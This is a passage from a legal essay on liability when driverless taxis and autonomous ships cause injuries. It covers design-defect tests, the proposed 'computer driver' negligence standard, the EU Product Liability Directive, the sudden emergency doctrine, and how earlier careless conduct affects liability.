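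The risk-utility test compares the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the pedestrian's lawyers propose software that slows from 40 to 35 km/h beside parked vans. Passing a 200-metre row then takes about 2.6 seconds longer, which costs about 1.4 cents if a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead once in every ten million such trips, and the resulting collision costs $500,000 on average, slowing down would save 5 cents per trip. That is more than the cost of the delay, so the faster design is probably defective. If people stepped out only once in every hundred million trips, the saving would be half a cent and the pedestrian's claim would probably fail.

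These figures are invented, and they ignore the delay to traffic behind the taxi. But they show that an accident's rarity does not by itself defeat a design claim, because a software precaution can also cost very little.

Her lawyers need to choose the alternative design carefully. They could propose software that swerves when it cannot stop, but in this case it would have injured the cyclist. The company could reply that such a design only moves the harm to someone else, and that on other streets it would endanger people who had been safe. The lawyers can avoid this objection by proposing a design that keeps the taxi out of the dilemma, for which it would drive more slowly or further from the vans. A design claim about a rare dilemma is therefore likely to become a dispute about how the taxi drove before the dilemma arose.

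Casey calls "strict" liability a misnomer for design claims because they have become so similar to negligence claims. He makes an exception for manufacturing defects, where a vehicle differs from its intended design. A faulty sensor on one taxi could make the company liable even if its quality control was excellent, provided that the fault caused the injury.

### The computer as a driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If an automated driving system drove negligently and caused an injury, the victim could sue the system's manufacturer for negligence. The computer would not become a legal person or pay anything itself. The manufacturer could still argue that the victim was partly to blame, as a human driver can.

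The pedestrian would have to prove that the taxi drove in a way that would be negligent for a human driver, and that this caused her injury. She would not need to prove that the code was flawed or that an engineer was careless. The proposal would restore much of the claim she would have had against a human taxi driver's employer.

A driver's duty begins well before the emergency. *Mind the Gaps* cites rules of Britain's Highway Code under which drivers should proceed cautiously and anticipate what others might do. The court would therefore examine the taxi's speed and position beside the vans as well as its braking. In ordinary motor cases, courts have often interpreted this duty strictly. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes an Australian law reform commission, which said in 1984 that the requirement of fault had "lost a great deal" of its original meaning in such cases. If courts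 treated computer drivers the same way, victims might recover compensation more easily than the word "negligence" suggests.

Koopman argues in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that product liability should keep its usual role but should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes. The pedestrian's case shows why negligence and product liability claims are both useful. If careful human drivers pass these vans at 40, the computer driver was probably not negligent, but a court might still find a defect because slowing to 35 was easy and would have saved her. If instead an obscure software fault had made the taxi run a red light, the driving would plainly have been negligent, even if the company had tested reasonably and missed the fault.

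The proposal also has a constitutional advantage in the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. Widen and Koopman want the states to keep their role when equipment replaces human drivers, rather than lose it to the federal government. Some states have already moved in this direction. Michigan law treats an engaged automated driving system as the driver for purposes of traffic law and, according to Casey, makes manufacturers assume liability when their driverless systems are at fault.

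Cars that share control with a human need further rules. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, distinguish testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes, and specify when responsibility passes from the computer to the human. They also limit findings of contributory negligence, so that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability merely because the interaction between human and machine was complicated.

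### Judging a trip or a fleet

Other scholars would compare the harm caused by whole groups of drivers. *Law Proofing the Future* describes Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to call an AI reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose human drivers cause four injuries per million miles and automated cars cause one. The average is 3.7 if humans drive 90 per cent of the miles, but 1.3 if they drive only 10 per cent. A new system that causes two injuries per million miles would pass in the first case and fail in the second, so the standard becomes stricter as safe automation spreads.

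Geistfeld would protect a manufacturer from design claims once its vehicles were at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Casey objects that nothing in tort law supports setting the threshold at twice as safe. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and he does not want manufacturers to ease their safety efforts after reducing that to 20,000.

Under either proposal, the pedestrian could lose without anyone examining how the taxi approached the vans. Koopman and Widen reject this narrow focus on average risk and treat avoiding negligent driving as a separate requirement. Their view is closer to how the law treats people, since a driver who carelessly hits someone is liable even after thirty years of driving safely.

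Judging the individual trip can still leave an injured person without compensation. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models comparative negligence by measuring how far each party fell below the required level of care. In a simple version, if the taxi fell short by two units and the pedestrian by one, the company would pay two-thirds of the loss. But if both were more careful than the law required, there is no shortfall to compare, and under fault rules the pedestrian would bear her own loss.

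### Nilsson v. General Motors

Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued over a computer's driving without relying on any special statute. On 7 December 2017 a Chevrolet Bolt was driving itself along Oak Street in San Francisco for Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. Jalopnik's *GM Settles Lawsuit With Motorcyclist Over Crash With Self-Driving Chevy Bolt* reports that a safety driver was at the wheel.

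According to Casey, the Bolt was moving at 12 mph in the centre lane when it began to merge into a gap on its left. A minivan ahead slowed, the gap started to close, and the Bolt returned to the centre lane. Nilsson had been riding between the lanes at about 17 mph and had accelerated into the space the Bolt was leaving. They collided and he fell, injuring his neck and shoulder. The police blamed Nilsson for overtaking on the right when it was unsafe.

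Nilsson sued General Motors in federal court in January 2018. He pleaded negligence, alleging that the car itself "drove in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane", although scholars had expected victims to bring product liability claims.

General Motors had given California's regulators a different account. As Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018) describes it, Nilsson had moved into the centre lane and "glanced the side" of the Bolt before falling. The company admitted no fault. The two sides told the court at the end of May 2018 that they had agreed to settle. General Motors attributed the settlement to a mutual wish to resolve the case, according to BBC's *GM settles self-driving legal action with California biker*. No judge decided whether a car can drive negligently or whether its maker owes a driver's duty of care.

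The choice of claim also affects the period a court examines. Once the minivan slowed, the Bolt may have had few good options, although at 12 mph it could perhaps have stopped where it was. But nothing had forced it to change lanes in heavy traffic, and a negligent driving claim could cover that lane change as well as the move back. A design claim would have required Nilsson to propose better software, such as software that checks more carefully whether the lane the car has just left is still clear.

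### Whether claimants can prove fault in software

Many scholars, several of whom Casey summarises, think that ordinary liability law will be inadequate for crashes involving automated vehicles. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin expect expensive disputes over obscure differences between algorithms, and would make manufacturers liable without a finding of fault. Bryan Choi argues that it is extremely difficult to prove that software caused an injury, or that it did so because of a defect.

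Casey replies that courts have never needed to understand a driver's brain to decide that someone drove badly. They judge conduct by traffic rules and other practical standards, and they can judge a computer's driving the same way. They can also apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which allows a jury to infer fault from the accident and its circumstances. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota after a car accelerated suddenly, although the claimants could not identify the exact cause in the software.

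Automated cars should make such inferences easier because they record so much. Casey counts 86 crashes in California between January 2014 and September 2018 in which the automated system was in control. He reports that authorities resolved fault in all of them, that none went to trial, and that the system was at fault in only two. These figures are encouraging, but the absence of trials is weak evidence that victims could prove their cases. Nilsson's case only partly fits the pattern, because General Motors settled even though the police blamed him.

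Casey is right that a claimant rarely needs to find the faulty line of code. But inferring fault from the accident itself is least useful when the car had no safe option. A car that accelerates by itself usually has something wrong with it, whereas even a careful driver may hit a person who steps out 10 metres ahead. The pedestrian would still need the logs and expert evidence, which could cost more than her claim is worth if her injuries are minor.

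### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has responded to these difficulties by changing the rules of proof. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

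A robotaxi company that builds vehicles only for its own fleet still counts as a manufacturer, because the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use. Older vehicles generally remain under the previous rules. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the starting date may bring an older product under the new rules. This could matter for cars whose driving software changes often.

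A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any ability the product has to keep learning. If the manufacturer retains control of the product after sale, for instance by supplying updates, courts can assess its safety up to the moment that control ends. A later, safer version of the software does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

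The pedestrian must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then require the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. It can also order the company to present technical material in an understandable form. She still has the burden of proof, but several presumptions may help her.

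| What happens or what she proves | What the court presumes | Possible effect in the taxi case |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Helps if the company withholds the logs of the approach |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | Helps if a binding rule required the software to slow down |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | Defect | Little help, since the taxi braked as intended |
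| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | Helps if passing vans at 40 is a defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | May help if experts cannot explain how the software chose its speed |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, logs might show that she stepped out only 5 metres ahead, in which case the taxi would have hit her even at 35 km/h. That would rebut the claim that a lower speed would have prevented the collision, but not that it would have reduced her injuries.

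The presumptions make technical facts easier to prove, but a court must still decide how much safety a pedestrian is entitled to expect from a car that cannot avoid hitting someone, including whether passing the vans at 40 was acceptable. If it finds a defect, another person's contribution to the accident does not reduce what the company owes the victim, although the victim's own fault may. If a defective taxi hit a cyclist while avoiding the pedestrian, the cyclist could therefore recover in full from the company, even if the pedestrian had been careless.

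The company also has a state-of-the-art defence. It must prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone, not just its own engineers, to discover the defect when it released the product or while the product remained under its control. The defence would be weak here because people stepping out from behind parked vehicles are a familiar danger. It might work better for an unusual failure that appears only after the software has learned from new data.

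### How far member states have adopted it

The directive does not apply directly, so each country must pass its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

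Some countries have acted since then. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported on 1 December that the new rules would cover software and AI from 9 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

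National laws will also differ. Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the state-of-the-art defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Finland's draft omits it. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding threshold than "excessive difficulties" for claimants who need a presumption, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. National rules that do not depend on a defect, such as those that make a vehicle's keeper liable without fault, remain in force alongside the directive. In a country that misses the deadline, someone injured by a new robotaxi may at first have to rely on those rules and the old product liability law.

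## The sudden emergency doctrine and whether a machine can rely on it

A defendant sued for negligence can argue that the danger came too fast for anyone to do better. American courts call this the sudden emergency doctrine, or sometimes the imminent peril doctrine. The California Court of Appeal explained in *Shiver v. Laramee* (2018) that the defendant must prove there was a sudden and unexpected emergency in which someone was, or appeared to be, in immediate danger of injury, and that the defendant did not cause it. The defendant must also prove that they acted as a reasonably careful person would have acted in similar circumstances, even if another course later turns out to have been safer.

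A human driver who hit the pedestrian behind the parked vans could try to prove all three. Courts have not settled whether the driverless taxi's company could do the same. The answer depends on why courts make this allowance for people.

### Shiver v. Laramee

In September 2014 Charles Laramee was driving a fully loaded articulated lorry along a Californian freeway as three cars came down a slip road ahead of him. One driver had been tailgating another, Michelle Adams. He overtook her with an obscene gesture, pulled into Laramee's lane and braked hard. Adams, who had merged behind him, slowed from 40 mph to almost a standstill. Joshua Shiver, who was merging behind Adams, braked too. Laramee braked and sounded his horn but hit Shiver's car. Shiver sued Laramee and the haulage company that employed him. The judge ruled for both defendants without a trial, and the appeal court agreed.

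Shiver argued that the emergency was not sudden, because Laramee had watched it develop from three-tenths of a mile away, or about 24 seconds at 45 mph. The court replied that the emergency was the braking, and that nobody expects merging cars to stop, since they normally speed up to match traffic.

On the second element, the court asked whether Laramee's driving had been a substantial factor in causing the emergency. It found that the black car's braking was the only cause, since Shiver would otherwise have merged safely.

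Shiver's expert disputed the third element, saying that a careful lorry driver would have slowed down or moved left. But Shiver himself had testified that Laramee slowed by 15 to 20 per cent and that another car was in the lane to the left. The court also rejected the argument that Laramee should have left a larger gap. The rule on following distances did not apply, because Shiver was joining from the side and had to give way, and Laramee could assume that he would. Laramee may have been talking on a hands-free phone, but he could not remember, and there was no evidence that a call had affected his driving.

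The decision was generous to Laramee. He had seen one driver harassing another, and a jury might have thought that sudden braking was a likely next step. The judges described it as a rare case in which the doctrine could succeed without a trial, but a Michigan appeal court upheld a similar ruling in December 2025, according to the State Bar of Michigan's summary of *Alejo v. Singh* (2025).

If a computer had been driving the lorry, its log would have shown exactly how much the lorry slowed and whether the left lane was free, so the company would not have needed the plaintiff's testimony to support its defence. But the log might also have shown that the software had tracked the black car's aggressive driving for 20 seconds without allowing for it.

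Shiver's case involved only braking, but a driver may also respond to one danger by creating another. In *Abdulkadhim v. Wu*, decided by the California Court of Appeal (2020), a driver came upon a car stopped in a freeway lane and quickly changed lanes. The law firm Severson explains that the doctrine concerns the danger the driver faced, not any danger the driver's response created for the claimant. On that reasoning, a human who swerved away from the pedestrian and hit the cyclist could still rely on the doctrine, but would have to prove that the swerve was reasonable.

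### Why some courts dropped the jury instruction

The usual rationale for the doctrine appears in *Young v. Clark*, a 1991 Colorado decision. Someone in an emergency has to act "based very largely upon impulse or guess", and so cannot be as accurate as a person with time to reflect. But the standard of care stays the same, and the emergency is just one of the circumstances in which a reasonable person might have to act.

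Section 9 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, has courts consider whether a person faced an unexpected emergency requiring a rapid response when they decide whether that person used reasonable care. An earlier Restatement, which the Arizona Supreme Court quoted in *Myhaver v. Knutson*, states that an unfortunate choice is not careless merely because the person would have rejected it with more time.

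If an emergency is only one of the circumstances jurors weigh, they may not need a separate instruction about it. The Colorado Supreme Court took this view in *Bedor v. Johnson* in 2013. Michael Johnson had lost control on ice near Telluride and slid into Richard Bedor's car. Johnson knew ice could form there, and witnesses disagreed about whether he had been speeding or drunk. The trial judge gave the emergency instruction, and the jury found Johnson not liable.

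The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the evidence did not justify the instruction, because Johnson knew there might be ice and because losing control is not a deliberate response. It then abolished the instruction for future cases. Courts had created it to soften a harsh rule that any carelessness by a claimant defeated the whole claim, and comparative fault had since replaced that rule. The instruction also repeated the ordinary standard of reasonable care and could mislead jurors. They might think the judge had already found an emergency that the defendant did not cause, apply a lower standard of care, or concentrate on the last few seconds and overlook the speeding.

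Justice Eid, dissenting, thought it very unlikely that these jurors had ignored Johnson's earlier driving, since most of the three-day trial was about it and the instruction covered only someone in an emergency "through no fault of his or her own". Her objection is strong on the facts of that trial, but it would be weaker in a driverless taxi case if the company presented a detailed reconstruction of the final second and the pedestrian had little evidence of how the taxi was driving before then.

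Other states have taken different positions. In *Bjorndal v. Weitman* (2008), the claimant attacked the instruction on similar grounds, and the Oregon Supreme Court concluded that the usual negligence instruction was enough. The Colorado judges relied on that conclusion. Arizona's court allowed the instruction in *Myhaver*, where a driver had swerved into oncoming traffic to avoid an apparent head-on collision. It also said that judges should seldom give it, according to Past Paper Hero's study brief *Myhaver v. Knutson*. Alaska does not recognise the defence, according to a survey of the states by the law firm MWL (2013).

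Even in states where judges no longer give juries the sudden emergency instruction, a defendant can still argue that there was no time to react. A Colorado jury deciding whether the taxi drove negligently could hear that the pedestrian appeared only 10 metres ahead. So whether or not a state keeps a separate doctrine, the important question is which of a machine's limits a court should count as part of the circumstances.

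### The Bywell Castle and ships without crews

English courts developed a similar rule for mistakes made in the "agony of the moment". The leading case arose from a collision on the Thames in 1878. The paddle steamer *Princess Alice* and the steamship *Bywell Castle* were approaching each other and would have passed safely, but when they were between 100 and 400 yards apart, the *Princess Alice* turned across the other ship's bows. The *Bywell Castle* then turned the wrong way, towards the *Princess Alice*, which sank.

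*Manoeuvring in the Agony of the Moment* (Crosbie, 2008) describes the two rulings that followed. The Admiralty Court blamed both ships, because its nautical advisers thought the *Princess Alice* would have stayed afloat if the *Bywell Castle* had not made the wrong turn. The Court of Appeal blamed only the *Princess Alice*. Its own advisers agreed that the turn was wrong but thought it had made no appreciable difference. That would have been enough to decide the case, but Lord Justice James added the principle for which it is remembered. A ship that puts another in extreme peril by its own misconduct cannot then complain of the other's mistake, because nobody can expect "perfect presence of mind, accurate judgement, and promptitude under all circumstances".

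Later courts applied the principle to other collisions. In *The Fagerstrand* (1929), a steamship failed to give way to a drifter (a fishing boat) in the North Sea in broad daylight. The court considered whether the drifter's last-minute turn was contributory negligence and gave judgment for the drifter. Crosbie notes that the principle has also become part of the general law of tort.

James directed his rule at the party who created the danger. In the taxi example, it might defeat a complaint by the pedestrian who stepped out, but it would not obviously defeat one by the cyclist, who put nobody in danger. He also reasoned explicitly about people, saying that courts should not expect more from men than ordinary men can do.

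An autonomous ship might have no human navigator aboard, and writers on these ships tend to look for fault elsewhere. *Collision Liability and Autonomous Ships*, published by IUMI, the marine insurers' association, argues that without human navigators a breach of the collision regulations would no longer indicate negligent navigation, so a court would have to ask whether the owner managed the ship carelessly. The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships Be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes* distinguishes software that the owner should have known was defective from software that made one bad decision in the moment. It reports the view that negligent monitoring of software would be hard to prove. Collin writes in a chapter on unmanned ships that blaming a remote crew will sometimes be far harder than blaming one on board.

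If an autonomous ship turned the wrong way because of a software error that no careful owner could have discovered, its owner may not need the *Bywell Castle* rule, because the owner was not at fault. The other ship's owner might then bear their own loss, even if their ship had done nothing to create the danger.

A programmer also has to decide beforehand what a ship will do when the collision regulations leave no good option. Crosbie shows that the modern rules would discourage the *Bywell Castle* from turning to port and leave her only the turn to starboard that the nautical advisers condemned, so her captain would have to rely on seamanship. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Collision Regulations and Autonomous Shipping* calls automating departures from a set of rules an inherent challenge when no human is involved.

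### Which human limits a computer shares

Judges have justified the doctrine on the grounds that people in sudden danger may panic and must guess. The case against applying it to machines starts from those grounds. Emmons (2020), in *The Reasonable Robot Standard*, asks whether an automated car's choice to kill one person instead of five would be premeditated, since its responses were programmed in advance.

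In *Young v. Clark*'s terms, the engineers resemble the person "who has had full opportunity to reflect" much more than the one acting on impulse, although "premeditated" is too strong if they never considered the exact situation.

Still, some of the taxi's limits have nothing to do with fear. Its brakes need distance, its sensors cannot see through a van, and its computer must act on uncertain information. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, imagines a drunken man in 2034 who trips off the pavement directly in front of a driverless car and dies. A human driver would have escaped blame because no reasonable person could have swerved in time, but in this story the car is instead judged by what a reasonable robot would have done. If no robot could have avoided him, the company should escape blame too. The stricter standard matters only when a machine could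 have avoided harm that a person could not.

A machine could sometimes rely on the sudden emergency doctrine, but a court should judge suddenness by what the machine could reasonably have detected. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by pointing to the weaknesses of human eyesight. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg on an unlit road in Arizona in 2018. They think a human driver would probably not have seen her in time. The car's lidar, which maps its surroundings with laser light, reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, long enough to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking. The danger was therefore not sudden for the car's sensors, though it would have been for an ordinary driver.

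Marchant and Bazzi also describe the opposite risk, that holding machines to a higher legal standard than people may delay cars that would save lives overall. Some judges may already be inclined to apply a higher standard. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports an experiment in which 967 American trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. If courts considered time pressure only for human drivers, they would put self-driving vehicles at a formal disadvantage in addition to this bias.

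Equal treatment does not, however, require identical allowances. *Mind the Gaps* suggests that people can reasonably expect an autonomous vehicle to be as safe as a human doing the same task, and it would compare the vehicle's behaviour with a human driver's. Taken literally, that comparison could excuse an autonomous taxi that waited a full second before braking, as a person might, even though it normally needs only 0.3 seconds. The allowance should depend on the taxi's own limits, so that it covers the time the brakes need but not a delay that only a human would have.

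The doctrine's protection against hindsight should also apply to autonomous systems. Marchant and Bazzi point out that after a crash, a claimant's expert can almost always suggest a few lines of code that would have prevented it. Before the crash, the developers had to choose among a practically unlimited number of possible improvements. A response can be reasonable even if another would have been safer, whether it comes from a frightened driver or a computer working with probabilities.

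How well the emergency doctrine works as a defence also depends on the type of claim. The doctrine answers a claim of negligence, and it fits best if the law treats the computer as a driver and judges how it drove. If the pedestrian instead alleges that engineers were careless months earlier, those engineers faced no emergency at the time. The doctrine has no formal role in a design defect claim, although the short time available is still relevant to how much a better design could have achieved. A company also has other defences to a design defect claim. Skadden notes that many states generally do not impose liability on a manufacturer that used reasonable care and met the state of the art.

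Companies can rely on the doctrine. Laramee's employer escaped liability along with him, and in *Elsner v. San Diego Gas & Electric Co.* (2023) a utility company was among the defendants who successfully relied on it after a death. But Laramee's employer was protected because its human driver had faced an emergency. A robotaxi company would have to persuade a court to make a similar allowance for software.

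### Dangers a company can foresee as a type

The court in *Shiver* said that a driver with the right of way does not have to foresee road rage. That is reasonable for one person but harder to accept for a large fleet. If a dangerous event happens once in every ten million trips, someone who makes 50,000 trips in a lifetime has about a 0.5 per cent chance of ever encountering it. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week will encounter it about once every 20 weeks.

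A developer may not know where or when an emergency will happen, but it can expect one and prepare for it. Marchant and Bazzi quote *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), in which a federal appeal court called collisions "statistically inevitable" and clearly foreseeable by the manufacturer. The same reasoning applies to many events that surprise individual drivers. In *Cirignano v. Miranda* (2025), a lorry driver pleaded sudden emergency after hitting a car while veering away from a ladder that had fallen from a pickup truck. A driver may face a falling ladder only once in a lifetime, but a developer should expect objects to fall off vehicles.

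The Colorado ice cases show how hard it can be to decide what counts as unexpected. In *Bedor*, the driver knew about a particular patch of ice. In the earlier *Kendrick v. Pippin*, a driver put her car into four-wheel drive because she expected icy roads, and the court held that the ice was therefore not unexpected. Justice Eid, citing *Kendrick*, replied that general awareness of road conditions does not rule out an emergency.

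If courts applied the result in *Kendrick* mechanically to robotaxis, a company that tested its software on scenarios with hidden pedestrians would lose the defence, because the tests would show that it expected them. A careless company that never considered them could still plead surprise. Courts can avoid this by asking what a reasonable company would have foreseen, which makes a hidden pedestrian foreseeable for both companies. Reports of near misses on this street would strengthen the case against a company, because its knowledge of the danger there would resemble Johnson's knowledge of the ice patch.

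The company cannot defend the design of its software by arguing that it had no time to decide how its cars should respond to a foreseeable type of danger. It can still defend the taxi's driving by arguing that this pedestrian appeared 10 metres ahead and that the taxi braked as hard as it could.

Marchant and Bazzi describe a danger that nobody foresaw, in which a car mistakes a green balloon floating behind a red traffic light for a green light and drives on. They expect a jury to hold the manufacturer liable anyway, because it released a product that it knew might behave dangerously in unanticipated situations. But the example is a poor test of the emergency doctrine, because the car created the danger by running the light. The defence would fail on the second element even though nobody foresaw the balloon.

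A better test would be a light aircraft making a forced landing on the road in front of the taxi. Few developers would have prepared for this, so the car would have to rely on general rules. Smith, in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, recommends such rules for emergencies: slow down, avoid people, avoid obstacles and stay in the lane. He accepts that this approach will sometimes fail. If the taxi followed sensible rules like these and still hurt someone, a court could treat it much like a human driver whose reasonable choice turned out badly. The company would have to defend its general rules, but should not have to explain why it had no specific rule for aircraft landing on the road.

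### No known robotaxi case

No robotaxi company is known to have raised the sudden emergency defence in a court filing, and no court is known to have ruled on whether one could. This does not show that companies have rejected the defence. General Motors settled with Oscar Nilsson before any judge considered how the car had driven. Lawyers also plead sudden emergency routinely, as in one Californian *Answer to Complaint* that lists it as the eleventh defence, so it may have been pleaded unnoticed in a robotaxi case that later settled.

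A company may also have a tactical reason to avoid the defence. The pedestrian normally has the burden of proof, but a defendant in California who relies on sudden emergency must prove every element of the defence, including that they did not cause the emergency. Advocate's *Preventing the abuse of the Sudden Emergency Doctrine* cites a 1934 case in which the defence failed because the defendant had been on the wrong side of the road.

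The taxi company would therefore have to produce evidence about the approach and defend its decision to let the taxi pass the vans at 40 km/h. Perfect braking would not be enough, because under the Restatement passage quoted in *Myhaver v. Knutson*, someone who responds carefully to an emergency can still be liable for the earlier conduct that produced it.

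## How earlier choices that created the danger affect liability

Suppose the driverless taxi again passes the parked vans at 40 km/h and the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, but this time the taxi swerves. It misses her and breaks the leg of the cyclist in the next lane. Assume that hitting her would have been much worse. Swerving was the right choice once she appeared, but in the ten seconds before that, the taxi drove too fast past a place that could hide people. At 35 km/h, it could have stopped without swerving.

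### Narrow and broad time frames

In *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law*, the legal scholar Mark Kelman (1981) argued that lawyers often determine the outcome of a criminal case by choosing how far back to look, usually without noticing the choice. A narrow time frame covers only the incident, while a broad one includes what led up to it.

Considering earlier events can help either side. It may show that a person in a state of "apparent choicelessness" got there by an earlier decision, as the cyclist would argue about the taxi. It may also show that someone who seemed to act freely committed a crime because of an earlier threat.

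Lawyers who consider an earlier moment must also decide whether to treat it and the later one as a single event. Kelman describes a woman who carelessly concludes that she must kill in self-defence and then kills on purpose. Her crime could be negligent or intentional, depending on how one describes what she did. Similarly, the taxi's approach to the vans was at most careless, but its software selected the swerve towards the cyclist.

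Kelman thought that lawyers had no rational basis for these choices and never explained them. *Reconsidering the Relationship among Voluntary Acts, Strict Liability, and Negligence* (2009), which acknowledges a "huge debt" to him, denies that criminal law is radically indeterminate. Kelman is right that nothing about the crash itself makes the last second the natural place to start, but the law's rules on causation and foreseeability exclude many earlier events.

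Investigators also have to decide how far back to look. Koopman reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the American road safety regulator asked whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school.

### Earlier carelessness in tort

If the cyclist sues for negligence, the company may argue that its taxi faced a sudden emergency. Even if a court let a machine's owner use that defence, it would not protect someone who caused the emergency. Here, the taxi could have stopped instead of swerving if it had been going 5 km/h slower. If a jury thinks that driving at 40 km/h was careless, the defence fails even if the taxi swerved well.

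The cyclist could accept that the swerve was justified and sue over the speed that made it necessary. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, discusses a 1936 Massachusetts case, *David v. Larochelle*, that supports such a claim. A sheriff issued a man a summons but forgot to fill in the man's name and the time he had to appear. When the man failed to come to court, the sheriff, unaware of the mistake, arrested him. The court held that the arrest was lawful, so claims for assault and false arrest failed, but the sheriff was liable for the damage his careless paperwork caused.

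He would still have to connect the earlier fault with his injury. Suppose the taxi had driven 500 metres of a previous street at 60 km/h, where the limit was 50, and so reached the vans six seconds early. If it had obeyed the limit, the pedestrian would have crossed before it arrived, and nobody would have been hurt. But speeding on that street did not make a collision beside the vans any more likely. On another day, it might have taken the taxi past them before she stepped out. Courts generally treat such a connection as a coincidence and don't impose liability for it.

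The injury must also result from the kind of danger that made the conduct careless. Driving fast past vans is careless because someone may step out and leave the driver with no good option. Hitting a bystander while trying to avoid that person is an ordinary result of that danger, so the cyclist's injury meets this requirement. An overdue emissions test on the taxi would be irrelevant.

Even a relevant fault may have made no difference. If the pedestrian had stepped out only 5 metres ahead, the taxi would still have had to swerve at 35 km/h, because it needs almost 10 metres to stop from that speed. The cyclist would then have to argue that a careful driver would have gone much slower than 35 km/h.

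Finally, the company is liable only if it was at fault, not merely because it helped create the danger. For example, the taxi may have driven close to the vans to give the cyclist more room. That reduced the distance from which it could see anyone stepping out, but driving there may still have been the careful choice.

### Model Penal Code section 3.02(2)

Criminal courts have to decide whether a defendant can rely on a justification when he created the need for it. Suppose a human had driven the taxi past the vans at 60 km/h, and the pedestrian had stepped out 25 metres ahead. At 40 km/h the driver could have stopped in about 20 metres, but at 60 he needed more than 36, so he swerved and broke the cyclist's leg. If prosecutors charge him with injuring the cyclist, he will plead necessity, the defence that he caused one harm to prevent a greater one.

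Section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, limits the necessity defence for defendants who recklessly or negligently brought about the situation they faced. A reckless defendant cannot use the defence against a charge that requires only recklessness, and a negligent one cannot use it against a charge that requires only negligence. Under the Code, a reckless person consciously ignores a serious risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a serious risk that he should have noticed. In both cases, his conduct must fall far below the standard of a careful person.

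| The driver's state of mind on the approach | Charge of knowingly injuring the cyclist | Charge of recklessly injuring him | Charge of negligently injuring him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless: he knew that people often stepped out there | Keeps the defence | Loses it | Loses it |
| Negligent: he should have realised this but did not | Keeps the defence | Keeps it | Loses it |

A driver who loses the defence is not automatically guilty, because the prosecutor must still prove the charge. The Code's drafters wanted to avoid convicting someone of an intentional crime when his only fault was recklessness or negligence.

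One of several problems Robinson found with the section is that it does not mention people who create the danger on purpose. Read literally, it lets someone who deliberately starts a forest fire keep a defence that a camper who starts one carelessly would lose. *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (DeGirolami, 2009) proposes reading the section as matching the defendant's fault in creating the danger to the fault the charge requires, so that someone who created the danger intentionally would also lose the defence to an intentional crime.

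It is also unclear which risk the defendant must have been careless about. Robinson imagines a camper whose defective exhaust starts a forest fire, and who then burns a strip of someone's land to protect a town. The camper could have been reckless about the exhaust but not about the fire, or about the fire without foreseeing any threat to the town. Our driver may have known he was speeding without considering that somebody might step out, let alone that he would have to hit a cyclist to miss her. A prosecutor's task is much harder if the driver must have been reckless about the risk of having to hit a cyclist.

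According to DeGirolami's survey, the statutes of Arkansas, Hawaii, Maine, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania follow the Code's wording closely. A stricter rule from New York is more common and removes the defence whenever the situation arose through the defendant's fault, so the merely negligent driver in the table would lose it against all three charges. Colorado's statute goes further and removes the defence if any of the defendant's conduct gave rise to the situation, even without fault. No state in the survey expressly allows the defence to someone who created the danger on purpose.

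Arizona denies the defence to someone who intentionally, knowingly or recklessly entered a situation in which he would *probably* have to commit the offence. This wording could leave the defence available in rare emergencies. If a pedestrian steps out on one trip in ten million, a swerve is not probable on any particular trip, even if the company was very careless.

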